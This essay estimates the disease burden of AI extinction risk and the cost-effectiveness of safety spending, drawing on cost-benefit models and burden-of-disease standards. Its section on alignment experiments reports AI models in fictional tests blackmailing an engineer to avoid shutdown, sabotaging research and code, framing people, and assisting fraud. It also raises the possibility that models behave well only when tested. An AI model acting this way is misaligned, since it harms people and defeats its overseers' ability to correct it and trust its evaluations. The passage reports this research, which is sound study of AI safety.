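The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk of extinction won't stay constant. People may be living through a "time of perils", in which new technology makes extinction likely for a few centuries before they learn to control the technology. Preventing extinction during that period would then secure a very long future.

*High risk, low reward* models this case. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk is 20% a century until the danger passes.

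| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

If the risk does not fall, the value is 0.1 centuries. The value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the danger lasts for 20 centuries, humanity will probably not survive it, so making the first century slightly safer adds little.

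Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad answers that the risks people worry about most, such as AI and engineered pathogens, come from new technology, not consumption. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but in practice each country would rather leave the expense to others.

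These are good reasons not to take a fall in risk for granted, but Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument most relevant to AI, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing other threats. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, takes up this argument and adds that AI may be a one-off risk. Nuclear war remains possible every year that the weapons exist, whereas people who get safely through the arrival of very advanced AI may not face the same danger again. The reply suggests, as a subjective judgement, a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

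Even a chance that small would dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the later hazard is 0.1% a year and a 10% chance that it is one in a million. The expected future after the danger is

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,900 years

and the unlikely safe case supplies 99% of it. Cutting this century's extinction risk by one percentage point then gains about 1,000 years of civilisation, or 8.4 trillion life-years. If the later hazard were certain to be 0.1%, the gain would be 10 years, or 83 billion life-years.

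Uncertainty about the hazard doesn't always increase the expected gain from reducing it. If the hazard is constant but unknown, removing one year's risk gains one year whether the true figure is 0.1% or 0.01%. The gain grows only if the later hazard might be lower than the hazard the programme reduces. An analyst who uses 10^16 life-years with 10 billion people in effect assumes a later hazard of about one in a million a year. Anyone less than certain of that should multiply the 10^16 life-years by the probability of reaching a hazard that low.

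### Population size and recovery

Thorstad's third objection is that large estimates assume a population near the most the Earth could support, while demographers expect it to shrink. Even if humanity were safe, there would be 10^16 life-years only if people kept having enough children. Fertility is already below replacement in most developed countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

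At 80 years each, 30 billion people would live 2.4 trillion life-years. Adding the 459 billion years that living people would lose gives 2.9 trillion, or 1.5 billion DALYs a year at the baseline hazard. That is about six times the figure for living people alone but thousands of times smaller than the figure with 10^16.

Nobody can forecast birth rates for a thousand years, and a small but lasting rise could reverse the decline. Thorstad considers whether such a rise might come from groups that keep having large families or from technology that makes raising children easier. Fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, and household technology has not stopped the decline so far. The projection makes 10^16 life-years a poor central estimate, but the average could still be very large. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a population of 10 billion lasting a million years still gets an expected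 10^14 life-years.

Alexandrie and Eden accept that the future population may be huge but deny that this makes preventing extinction uniquely valuable. The usual argument for its unique value, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that killing everyone is far worse than killing 99% of people, because survivors could rebuild. This argument depends on the population eventually returning to the level it would have reached without the disaster.

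Alexandrie and Eden test this assumption in three models of how people decide to have children.

- **Social norms set family size.** If half the population dies, the survivors have families of the usual size and the population stays half as large as it would otherwise have been.
- **Natural resources limit the population.** Survivors have more land and other resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers. Economists call this the Malthusian model.
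- **Parents weigh income against time.** Labour is scarce after a disaster, so wages rise. Higher income lets people afford more children, but time away from work costs them more. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of this model, known as Barro–Becker, disasters that kill more than about 13% of people cause an even larger percentage fall in the long-run population.

The non-Malthusian results arise because nothing fixed pulls the population back to its old size. The clearest case is a war that kills half of humanity and destroys half of its buildings and machines. Each survivor has as much equipment as before and earns the same wage, so people have no economic reason to change how many children they have. The population then stays at half the size it would have been without the war.

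To turn this into a claim about value for money, they divide the percentage of all current and future lives lost by the percentage of current lives lost. The ratio is 100/100 = 1 for extinction and 50/50 = 1 for the war. If the population fully recovered, the war's ratio would be close to zero. Even in the Malthusian model, saving lives isn't uniquely valuable, because a permanent increase in natural resources, such as farmland, would also permanently raise the population.

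A ratio of 1 means equal value for money only if governments already divide their spending so that an extra dollar saves the same number of current lives against every threat. That is a strong assumption, given how loosely NIH funding follows disease burden. If governments neglect extinction risks more than wars, preventing extinction could still be better value for money.

Alexandrie and Eden also calculate what it would cost to raise the population permanently. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and adding one person's share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. Using another estimate of 10^24 expected future lives, they find that $100 spent this way yields 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times the published figure for biosecurity. They warn against taking this result literally. The calculation also mixes incompatible assumptions. The 10^24 figure is based on how many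 people various regions of space could support, but if resources limit the population, one extra life today would not permanently raise it.

The argument about recovery is more persuasive than that example, and it affects the choice of AI outcomes. In the 2022 forecasts, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction and about a 9% chance of a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors. If such a disaster would kill half of humanity and the population would never recover, the expected long-run loss is 4.5% of all future lives, compared with 3% for extinction.

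### The comparison with GBD

A total that includes future lives cannot be compared with GBD figures, because GBD leaves out the descendants that people who die of disease would have had. A child who dies of malaria might have had children and grandchildren. *The discount rate is not zero* estimates that saving one life today affects another 93 people over the rest of humanity's expected existence. If each of them lived 70 years, one death would mean the loss of more than 6,500 life-years beyond those counted in GBD.

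Adding descendants to every row would also change the ranking of the diseases. Most people who die of heart disease would not have had more children, so its burden would grow much less than that of neonatal disorders.

How much counting future generations adds to the burden of diseases depends on the population model. If the population fully recovers after deaths, diseases eliminate no future lives in the long run, and the expected burden of extinction remains far larger. If norms set family size, each child's death makes later generations smaller. With 10^16 future life-years and 8.3 billion people alive, one person's share of the future is about 1.2 million life-years. A disease that killed a million children a year would then cause a loss of roughly 1.2 trillion life-years a year, compared with an expected loss of 5.1 trillion from the baseline extinction risk. The ratio is 4.3 to 1, the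 same as the ratio of their expected deaths, so the size of the future does not affect the comparison under this model.

A ranked list built on GBD should therefore use 459 billion DALYs for extinction, which counts only the loss to people alive at the time. An analyst who thinks future generations matter can report the loss of those future lives in a separate column and state the later hazard and population assumed in calculating it.

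## Estimating how much research reduces the risk

An expected burden shows how large a problem is, but a funder also needs to know how much of it a research programme would remove. The usual measure is the cost of averting one DALY:

cost per DALY = spending / (fall in probability × DALYs lost if the catastrophe happens)

For example, if $1 billion of research lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it averts 0.0001 × 459 billion ≈ 46 million expected DALYs, at about $22 each. Funders know what they spend, and the DALYs come from the life table, but nobody has a record of how far research lowers the probability, so most analysts assume a figure.

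### Percentage points and diminishing returns

"Cuts the risk by 1%" can mean two things. If the risk is 5%, a cut of one percentage point takes it to 4%, while a proportional cut of 1% takes it to 4.95%. Confusing them changes the cost per DALY by a factor of 20. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1% was proportional.)

If research cuts a risk by a fixed proportion, the benefit depends on the starting risk. Removing a tenth of an extinction risk averts 2.3 billion DALYs if the risk is 5%, but 184 million if it is 0.4%. Two people who agree on the proportion may therefore disagree about the research's cost per DALY by a factor of 12.

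*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from paying customers to safety research during 18 months of rapid progress. In the model, this reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The reductions are 24 and 11 percentage points, but the cumulative hazard over the period falls by about half in both cases. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from risk judgements, so the halving follows from assumptions about how quickly safety research works.

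Funders also need to distinguish the average effect of all spending from the effect of the next dollar. Suppose the world has spent $1 billion on research, the extinction risk is 5%, and each doubling of total spending removes 5% of the remaining risk.

| Total spending | Extinction risk | Cost per DALY of the latest increase |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5.00% | – |
| $2 billion | 4.75% | $0.87 |
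| $4 billion | 4.51% | $1.83 |
| $8 billion | 4.29% | $3.86 |
| $16 billion | 4.07% | $8.13 |

The extra $15 billion averts DALYs at an average cost of $3.52 each, but the last $8 billion of it costs more than twice as much per DALY. A funder who used the average to judge a new grant would underestimate the grant's cost per DALY.

Returns to research might also increase as spending grows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If safety depends on finishing a long piece of work, early spending may reduce the risk little by itself, while the spending that completes the work may reduce it a great deal.

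### A cost-benefit test for the US government

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether the United States should pay for a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and give no weight to the existence of future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

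They start from Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17% a century

and, at a constant hazard,

1 − 0.83^(1/10) = 1.85% a decade

At least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would die, so each American's risk over the decade is 5/9 × 1.85% = 1.03%. Some people would die of something else first, which lowers the risk to about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

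Ord's 10% for AI is too high for this purpose, because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive. The 3% for pandemics is too low, because it omits disasters that kill 5 billion people and from which civilisation recovers. Neither problem affects the cost-benefit result, which uses only the fall in risk:

1. The measures cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.
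3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for the VSL, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley put the cost at less than $400 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test. They deliberately chose a low value of a statistical life (VSL) and a high discount rate. With the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit would be about $1.6 trillion.

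They give much less support for the 0.1 points. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours in 2025 that differ only in the things we are unsure about. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. They call this "a low bar" and say that they don't have space for a full defence. But one world in 1,000 is the same as 0.1 percentage points. The claim sounds more demanding as a share of catastrophes. Without the measures, about 18 in every 1,000 worlds would have a catastrophe, so the measures must prevent roughly one in 18 of them. Their own best guess is 0.5 points, which would mean preventing more than a quarter.

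If the true effect is ten times smaller, 0.01 points, the benefit falls to $65 billion and the package returns 16 cents on the dollar, or 40 cents with the more generous VSL and discount rate. Under the conservative assumptions, the package breaks even at an effect of 0.062 points, about 60% of the assumed 0.1 points.

The result is also sensitive to the dollar value placed on a year of healthy life. At $100,000 the benefit is about $412 billion, barely above the cost, and at $50,000 it is about $206 billion. Shulman and Thornley believe many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost at $50,000.

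A single figure for the whole package is of little use for assessing AI research, which accounts for only a small part of the spending. The package's itemised costs total $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

The pandemic measures, which cost about $30 billion a year, have a separate justification. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. A pandemic like COVID-19 has struck about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent a fifth of such pandemics to achieve that cut. Shulman and Thornley think they could easily do so.

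The $10 billion for AI has to be justified separately, but it needs a much smaller reduction in risk to break even. If each reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the spending breaks even by cutting the decade's risk by 0.0015 points. If Ord's estimate of 10% a century is right, the AI risk is about 1.05% a decade, and the research would have to remove about 1/700 of it.

The whole package averts 0.001 × 5 billion × 55.3 = 277 million DALYs (the unit used in the ranked list) worldwide, at about $1,450 per DALY. If the effect were ten times smaller, each DALY averted would cost $14,500.

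### Jones's case for spending 1% of GDP

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the US response to COVID-19, which gave up about 4% of GDP to fight a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened.

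These sums are what people would pay to remove the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner's calculation has the same limit. They find that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%, but they compare a risky future with one in which safety is certain. (They attribute the 1% to Yann LeCun, whose estimate in their own list is more than 100 times lower.)

Jones goes further by modelling how much spending would lower the risk:

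risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^x]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that research could ever remove, x is total spending in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both 0.5. Spending one year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending cuts it below 0.5%.

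The baseline is "selfish" because people count only their own remaining lives. The danger arrives after ten years, and society chooses what share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk until then. Jones finds that the best share is 15.8% a year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if research can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years.

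| Result of the simulations | Selfish | Plus one future generation | Initial risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which at least 1% is justified | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs in which the best amount is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

The main conclusion is that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion for the United States.

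However, these shares appear to rest on a mistake with units. The model calculates the risk reduction from ten years of spending but compares the benefit with only one year's cost. Jones's figures imply that people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all of the removable risk. Yet in the baseline they pay 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP, to eliminate two thirds of it.

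When costs and benefits cover the same period, the first dollar spent in the baseline brings only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. A rough recalculation of the selfish simulations suggests that only about 15% of runs would justify any spending, or about half if the initial risk can be as high as 10%.

The case for large spending then depends on a higher risk or more effective research. If the initial risk is 5%, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. If the initial risk is 1% but spending a tenth of a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, the model supports spending about 2% a year.

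Jones also gives a quicker estimate, which assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its level. The result is 1.8% of GDP. The same correction reduces this to 0.18% a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year for the United States. This is closer to the modest conclusion in Jones's August 2025 slides that $100 billion is straightforward to justify.

The economist Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* comes close to raising the problem when it compares the quick estimate, about $1,000 per person, with the model's 16% of $86,000, or about $13,800. Most of the commentary is about other issues. With COVID-19, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were avoiding, but it is less clear what an "investment" in AI safety consists of. Many proposed safety measures would also slow AI development,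 so a model that treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI leaves out part of the cost.

Lashkari suggests two changes to how society sets its spending in Jones's model. A government that distrusts every probability estimate might prepare for the worst plausible one instead of using an average, which would usually mean spending more. It might also learn about the danger as AI develops and adjust its budget each year, whereas Jones's society decides once at the start.

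### Which standard to compare with

A project can look like excellent value compared with American road safety but poor value compared with malaria prevention. The US government will pay about $10 million to save an American life, while top global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, or 2,000 times less.

Suppose a funder has $500 million for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. At $10 million per life, the research has to save 50 American lives on average to break even. Extinction would kill all 340 million Americans, so the research has to lower the probability of extinction by 50 / 340 million, or about 1 in 6.8 million. A charity could use the same money to save 100,000 lives. To match that, the research has to lower the probability by 100,000 / 8.3 billion (the world population), or 1 in 83,000 (0.0012 percentage points). Using the charities'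 $100 per DALY gives almost the same answer, 1 in 92,000.

The second bar is about 80 times higher than the first, rather than 2,000 times, because it includes lives saved anywhere in the world. The first includes only American lives, and Americans make up about 4% of the people at risk.

The next table shows how much a budget of $500 million would reduce the risk under Jones's assumptions and under Shulman and Thornley's. The calculation for Jones uses the effect of the first dollars spent and a US GDP of $31 trillion. The calculation for Shulman and Thornley treats their package as equally effective per dollar at any size.

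| For $500 million | American lives | Lives worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to match a $10 million VSL | 50 | – |
| Needed to match top charities | – | 100,000 |
| Saved on Jones's baseline | 19 | 460 |
| Saved on Shulman and Thornley's assumption | 230 | 6,300 |

On Shulman and Thornley's assumption, the spending easily passes the American test but falls short of the charity test by a factor of 16. Jones's baseline fails both tests. Their figures were not meant for this comparison, and most of Shulman and Thornley's package is not AI research, but they show that justifying a large budget for the US government does not justify a charitable foundation moving money out of global health.

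Such a foundation might still choose alignment research if it thinks its money would achieve more than these averages. Matching the charities requires removing about one part in 2,500 of the extinction risk if that risk is 3%, or one part in 330 if it is 0.4%. The right comparison depends on what the funder would otherwise do with the money, so a transport department and a malaria funder can reach opposite conclusions from the same forecast.

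Governments may not be willing to pay the official VSL to prevent extinction. Chevalier (2025) tests this in *Existential AI risk* using asteroid defence. The United States spent an estimated $3 billion on a programme that changed an asteroid's path in 2022. Chevalier guesses that the programme halved the risk to Americans, which lowers their chance of dying in an impact over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies.

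Chevalier counts some impacts that would destroy only a city as if they would kill every American. Excluding them raises the cost per life saved to about $1.2 million, still far below the value of a statistical life (VSL). At $750,000 per life saved, $500 million of alignment research would have to save about 670 Americans, nearly three times as many as under Shulman and Thornley's assumption.

Low spending on asteroid defence does not prove that people think extinction matters less than the deaths it would cause. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. Chevalier suggests that people may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the expense to others, and with AI they may even have a reason to counteract other countries' caution. If the United States slowed its AI development, a poorer country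 might speed up its own to gain the economic benefits.

### The value of one more researcher

Some people try to estimate what a single researcher contributes, usually to help someone choose between working on AI safety and earning money to donate. They multiply several assumptions together, for example that the risk of extinction is 3%, that the field will do 15,000 researcher-years of work in total, and that each doubling of that work removes 5% of the risk.

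1. One more researcher-year lowers the probability by about 1 in 6.8 million.
2. With 8.3 billion people at risk, that saves an expected 1,230 lives.
3. If there is a 70% chance that someone equally good would have done the job anyway, the figure falls to 370.
4. If a new graduate produces 30% as much as the average researcher, it falls to 110.

At $5,000 per life, the graduate's year of work is worth a donation of about $550,000.

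One calculation of this type, posted online in 2026, arrived at about $5 million a year. It used a lower risk of catastrophe, 0.75%, but included future generations, for a total of about 90 billion people. After a reader objected, its author admitted that the forecasters cited for the 0.75% had given 25%. Correcting that input alone would multiply the answer by more than 30.

The estimate of 5% per doubling is even less certain than the probability, because nobody has measured it. If it were 0.5%, the graduate's year would be worth $55,000, which is less than many graduates could donate from a highly paid job. The calculation also assumes that work done now will still be useful when the dangerous systems arrive, and that the researcher never makes matters worse.

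The comparison with donations changes again if the donor would give to AI safety instead of global health. If the field is shorter of money than of people, a donation that pays for an experienced researcher could achieve more than a graduate who takes the job.

### What alignment experiments can measure

Experiments can show how often an AI system misbehaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from acting badly in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one test, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and in others it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

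Training an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations to misbehave reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much training data it fell to about 1%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people facing their own dilemmas, worked just as well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

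These are large effects for modest amounts of training, but we cannot tell from them how much the probability of catastrophe changed. A fall from 22% to 1% removes 95% of the misbehaviour in the test. The experiment is consistent with a 3% extinction risk falling in the same proportion, to about 0.14%. It is also consistent with the risk not falling at all, which might happen if the catastrophe would come from a more capable system that behaves well whenever people test it.

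Kutasov and colleagues give a reason to doubt the proportional version. Training on situations like the test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits that used other situations. Training on advice about dilemmas did reduce misbehaviour in the audits, so researchers can at least tell a narrow fix from a more general one. New failures also keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

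An analyst can use such evidence by splitting the effect into steps. Suppose a $500 million programme has a 20% chance of finding a method that works on much more powerful systems, companies have a 50% chance of adopting it only because of the programme, and the method would then remove 5% of a 3% extinction risk. The expected fall is

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.05 × 3% = 0.015 percentage points

and the cost is about $7 per DALY. If the method would remove only 0.1% of the risk, the cost rises to about $360, which is worse than the best charities.

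Researchers can test the first step by checking whether methods developed on older models still work on newer ones, and companies' training records can show whether those methods are adopted. The share of the risk removed is much harder to estimate. Counts of serious incidents in everyday use would be better evidence than scores on fictional tests, but those incidents would still be far less harmful than extinction. For the last step, analysts have to rely on forecasts, ideally from people who estimate the risk both with and without the programme.

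It is easy to measure how long a training delay lasts, but hard to measure how it affects the date of a catastrophe. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off training its next model until at least January to work on safety and security. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

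If the delay postponed a catastrophe with a 5% probability by the full six weeks, 8.3 billion people would gain an expected 48 million life-years. The best charities could match that for about $4.8 billion. If rival companies kept going and the delay postponed the catastrophe by only one day, the gain would be 1.1 million life-years, which the charities could match for about $110 million. Delaying would lower the probability of the catastrophe, rather than just postpone it, only if Anthropic's researchers used the extra weeks to make the model safer or if the delay gave others time to do so.

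### When research makes things worse

The formula also works for research that raises the probability of catastrophe, where spending adds DALYs instead of averting them. A safety technique can make an AI system more useful and so speed up the race to build stronger ones. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities, and finds that this affects which safety budgets a regulator can afford. A weak result can also raise the risk by reassuring people who should stay worried.

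Kutasov and colleagues describe a more specific danger. When a company trains a model on situations similar to those in its safety test, the model's score improves but most of its other bad behaviour remains, and the test becomes worse at detecting that behaviour.

People in the field disagree too. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about Jones's paper, observes that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse many others of increasing it. ("Ooms" are orders of magnitude, so the title means that spending should be more than 1,000 times higher.) The accusations cannot all be right, but they are a reason to give some probability to the work doing harm.

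Suppose a $500 million programme has a 70% chance of lowering the extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected fall is

(0.7 × 0.01) − (0.3 × 0.01) = 0.004 percentage points

and the cost rises from $11 to $27 per DALY. The programme is still good value. If the harmful outcome would raise the risk by 0.03 points instead, the expected result is an increase of 0.002 points, or 9 million extra DALYs, and a larger budget would make things worse. A funder therefore gains more from choosing projects that are unlikely to backfire than from refining the estimate of how much the good ones achieve.

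## Judging forecasts by the evidence standards of epidemiology

An estimate of heart disease deaths has to follow written rules about data, methods and uncertainty before it enters the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). A forecast of an AI catastrophe follows no such rules, although the two would appear side by side in a ranked list. Forecasters could meet some of GBD's requirements today, but others require records of deaths, which would exist only after a catastrophe.

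### What an estimate needs to enter GBD

GBD 2023 draws on more than 310,000 data sources, including death registers, household surveys, disease registries and published studies. Sources often define the same disease differently, so the researchers compare results under two definitions for people of the same age and sex in the same place and year, and use the difference to correct the remaining data. Where a country has little data, they use statistical models to estimate the missing values. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* describes the models, and the code is public.

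The researchers estimate the uncertainty of each result by running the calculation 250 times, each with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. They publish the average of the 250 results and a 95% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5%.

GBD also follows GATHER, a reporting checklist drawn up by a working group that WHO convened. *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016) lists its 18 items. Researchers have to report who funded the work, how they chose their data, what formulas they used and which sources of uncertainty they left out. Following the checklist gives other researchers what they need to judge a study, though, as Stevens and colleagues point out, it does not make the study good.

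For risk factors, researchers must also show that exposure is associated with more disease. They measure this by relative risk, the rate of disease in exposed people divided by the rate in unexposed people, so a relative risk of 1 means no difference. Brauer, Roth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors* that GBD adds a new pairing of a risk factor with a disease only if the 95% interval for its relative risk excludes 1. An existing pairing stays unless the narrower 90% interval includes 1, which keeps the list of pairings stable between rounds. Under these rules, GBD 2021 added 118 pairings and removed 25, for a total of 631.

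### How a star rating is computed

A pairing can pass that test even if the studies behind it disagree widely. *The Burden of Proof studies* (Zheng, Afshin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stricter measure. It widens the range of plausible relative risks to reflect differences between studies, then takes the end of the range closest to no effect, which is the 5th percentile for a harmful exposure.

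For a risk factor that people either have or don't have, *Health effects associated with exposure to intimate partner violence against women* gives the score as

score = ln(relative risk at the 5th percentile) / 2

Suppose studies find, on average, that an exposure doubles the risk of a disease. If the studies agree closely, the 5th percentile of the relative risk might be 1.44, which gives a score of ln(1.44)/2 = 0.18 and a rating of three stars. If they agree less, the 5th percentile might be 1.04, for a score of 0.02 and two stars. If they disagree enough that it falls to 0.9, the score is negative and the rating is one star, although the average effect is the same in all three cases.

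| Stars | Score | Increase in risk on the cautious reading | Pairings in GBD 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Below 0 | None | 52 |
| Two | 0 to 0.14 | Up to 15% | 79 |
| Three | 0.14 to 0.41 | 15% to 50% | 55 |
| Four | 0.41 to 0.62 | 50% to 85% | 13 |
| Five | Above 0.62 | Over 85% | 12 |

Exposures such as smoking come in many levels, so Zheng and colleagues calculate the cautious value at each level and average its logarithm over the range that contains most of the data. The estimated effect of smoking on lung cancer varies widely across their 78 studies. For someone who has smoked a pack a day for 20 years, the relative risk is 5.1, with an interval from 1.8 to 15. The link still gets five stars because, even by the cautious value, smoking roughly doubles the risk. Eating 50 grams of unprocessed red meat a day raises the risk of heart disease by 9% on average, but the cautious value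 across the usual range of consumption is an increase of only 1%, which is barely enough for two stars.

### Where a catastrophe forecast fails

| Requirement | Does a forecast of extinction from AI meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the outcome | No | It has never happened |
| Documented method | Sometimes | Carlsmith published an estimate for every step, but many forecasters give only a number |
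| Interval from repeated draws | Not in the same sense | The ranges for the inputs would be guesses too |
| GATHER checklist | It could meet most items | They mainly require disclosure |
| Relative risk clear of 1 | No | There is no unexposed group to compare |
| Star rating | No | The score is calculated from relative risks |

Forecasters can use the GATHER checklist, even though it formally covers only estimates of past and current health. Stevens and colleagues suggest that it may be useful to people producing other health estimates, and *Ancillary health effects of climate mitigation scenarios as drivers of policy uptake* found that studies projecting the health benefits of climate policy mostly comply with it already. A forecaster could publish the exact question, the individual answers, the averaging method and the funding sources with almost no extra work.

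The relative risk test is much harder to pass. Researchers can compare smokers with non-smokers, but everybody would be exposed to an AI system capable of killing everyone, so there would be no comparison group. GBD waives the test when a disease is attributable to a risk factor by definition. It attributes all diabetes to high blood sugar, for example, and could attribute all deaths in an AI takeover to AI in the same way. The waiver removes the need for a comparison group, but researchers would still have no deaths to count.

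An analyst could try to apply the star ratings' cautious principle by using a very low forecast instead of the average. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the lowest 5% of answers were 0%, so the estimated burden would be zero. This roughly corresponds to a one-star rating, which means that the evidence is compatible with no effect.

None of these failures shows that the risk is small. The rules keep GBD from attributing harm to an exposure that doesn't cause it, and they work well when the harm is already happening and researchers can wait for more studies. For a catastrophe that can happen at most once, the data would arrive only after it was too late to prevent the harm.

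### Intervals and opinions

GBD's interval for heart disease, 176 to 209 million DALYs, describes uncertainty about a single quantity, the burden in 2023. The interval depends on the data and the model, and better data would usually narrow it.

The middle 90% of answers in the survey of AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. This range measures their disagreement. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not reduce it. If every respondent read the same persuasive essay and settled on 5%, the range would shrink to zero, even if the essay was wrong.

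GBD's own procedure doesn't produce a useful estimate of a catastrophe's expected burden. At the baseline risk of 5% over a century, the expected burden is 236 million DALYs a year. In 250 simulations of the year 2026, there is an 88% chance that no run contains a catastrophe, which would make the estimate zero. If one run did contain a catastrophe, the estimate would be 1.8 billion DALYs. In both cases the uncertainty interval would run from zero to zero and exclude the expected burden.

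The useful interval for a catastrophe is therefore an interval for its probability. An analyst could write "between 0.4% and 10% by 2100", but should say where the range comes from. Otherwise, a reader who sees it beside GBD's intervals will assume that it has a 95% chance of containing the true probability, which nobody has shown.

### Judgement inside burden studies

Burden researchers use judgement too, so the contrast is less sharp than these rules suggest. In GBD 2023, the uncertainty intervals for relative risks calculated with the burden-of-proof method account for disagreement between studies for every risk factor except tobacco. The researchers excluded it for tobacco after concerns about how the wide intervals would affect policy.

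WHO's estimates of disease from contaminated food rely much more heavily on judgement. People can catch salmonella from food, water, animals or one another, and in most countries no study shows how the cases divide between these routes. A WHO group asked 72 experts to estimate the share from each route for 19 hazards across 14 regions (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016, *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*). The experts were unpaid and served on panels of 6 to 15.

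The organisers first tested the experts with 10 to 12 "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers knew or would soon be able to look up. For example, the experts had to estimate the rate of confirmed campylobacter infections in the European Union in 2012. They answered by telephone without consulting sources. For each question, they gave a middle estimate and a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value.

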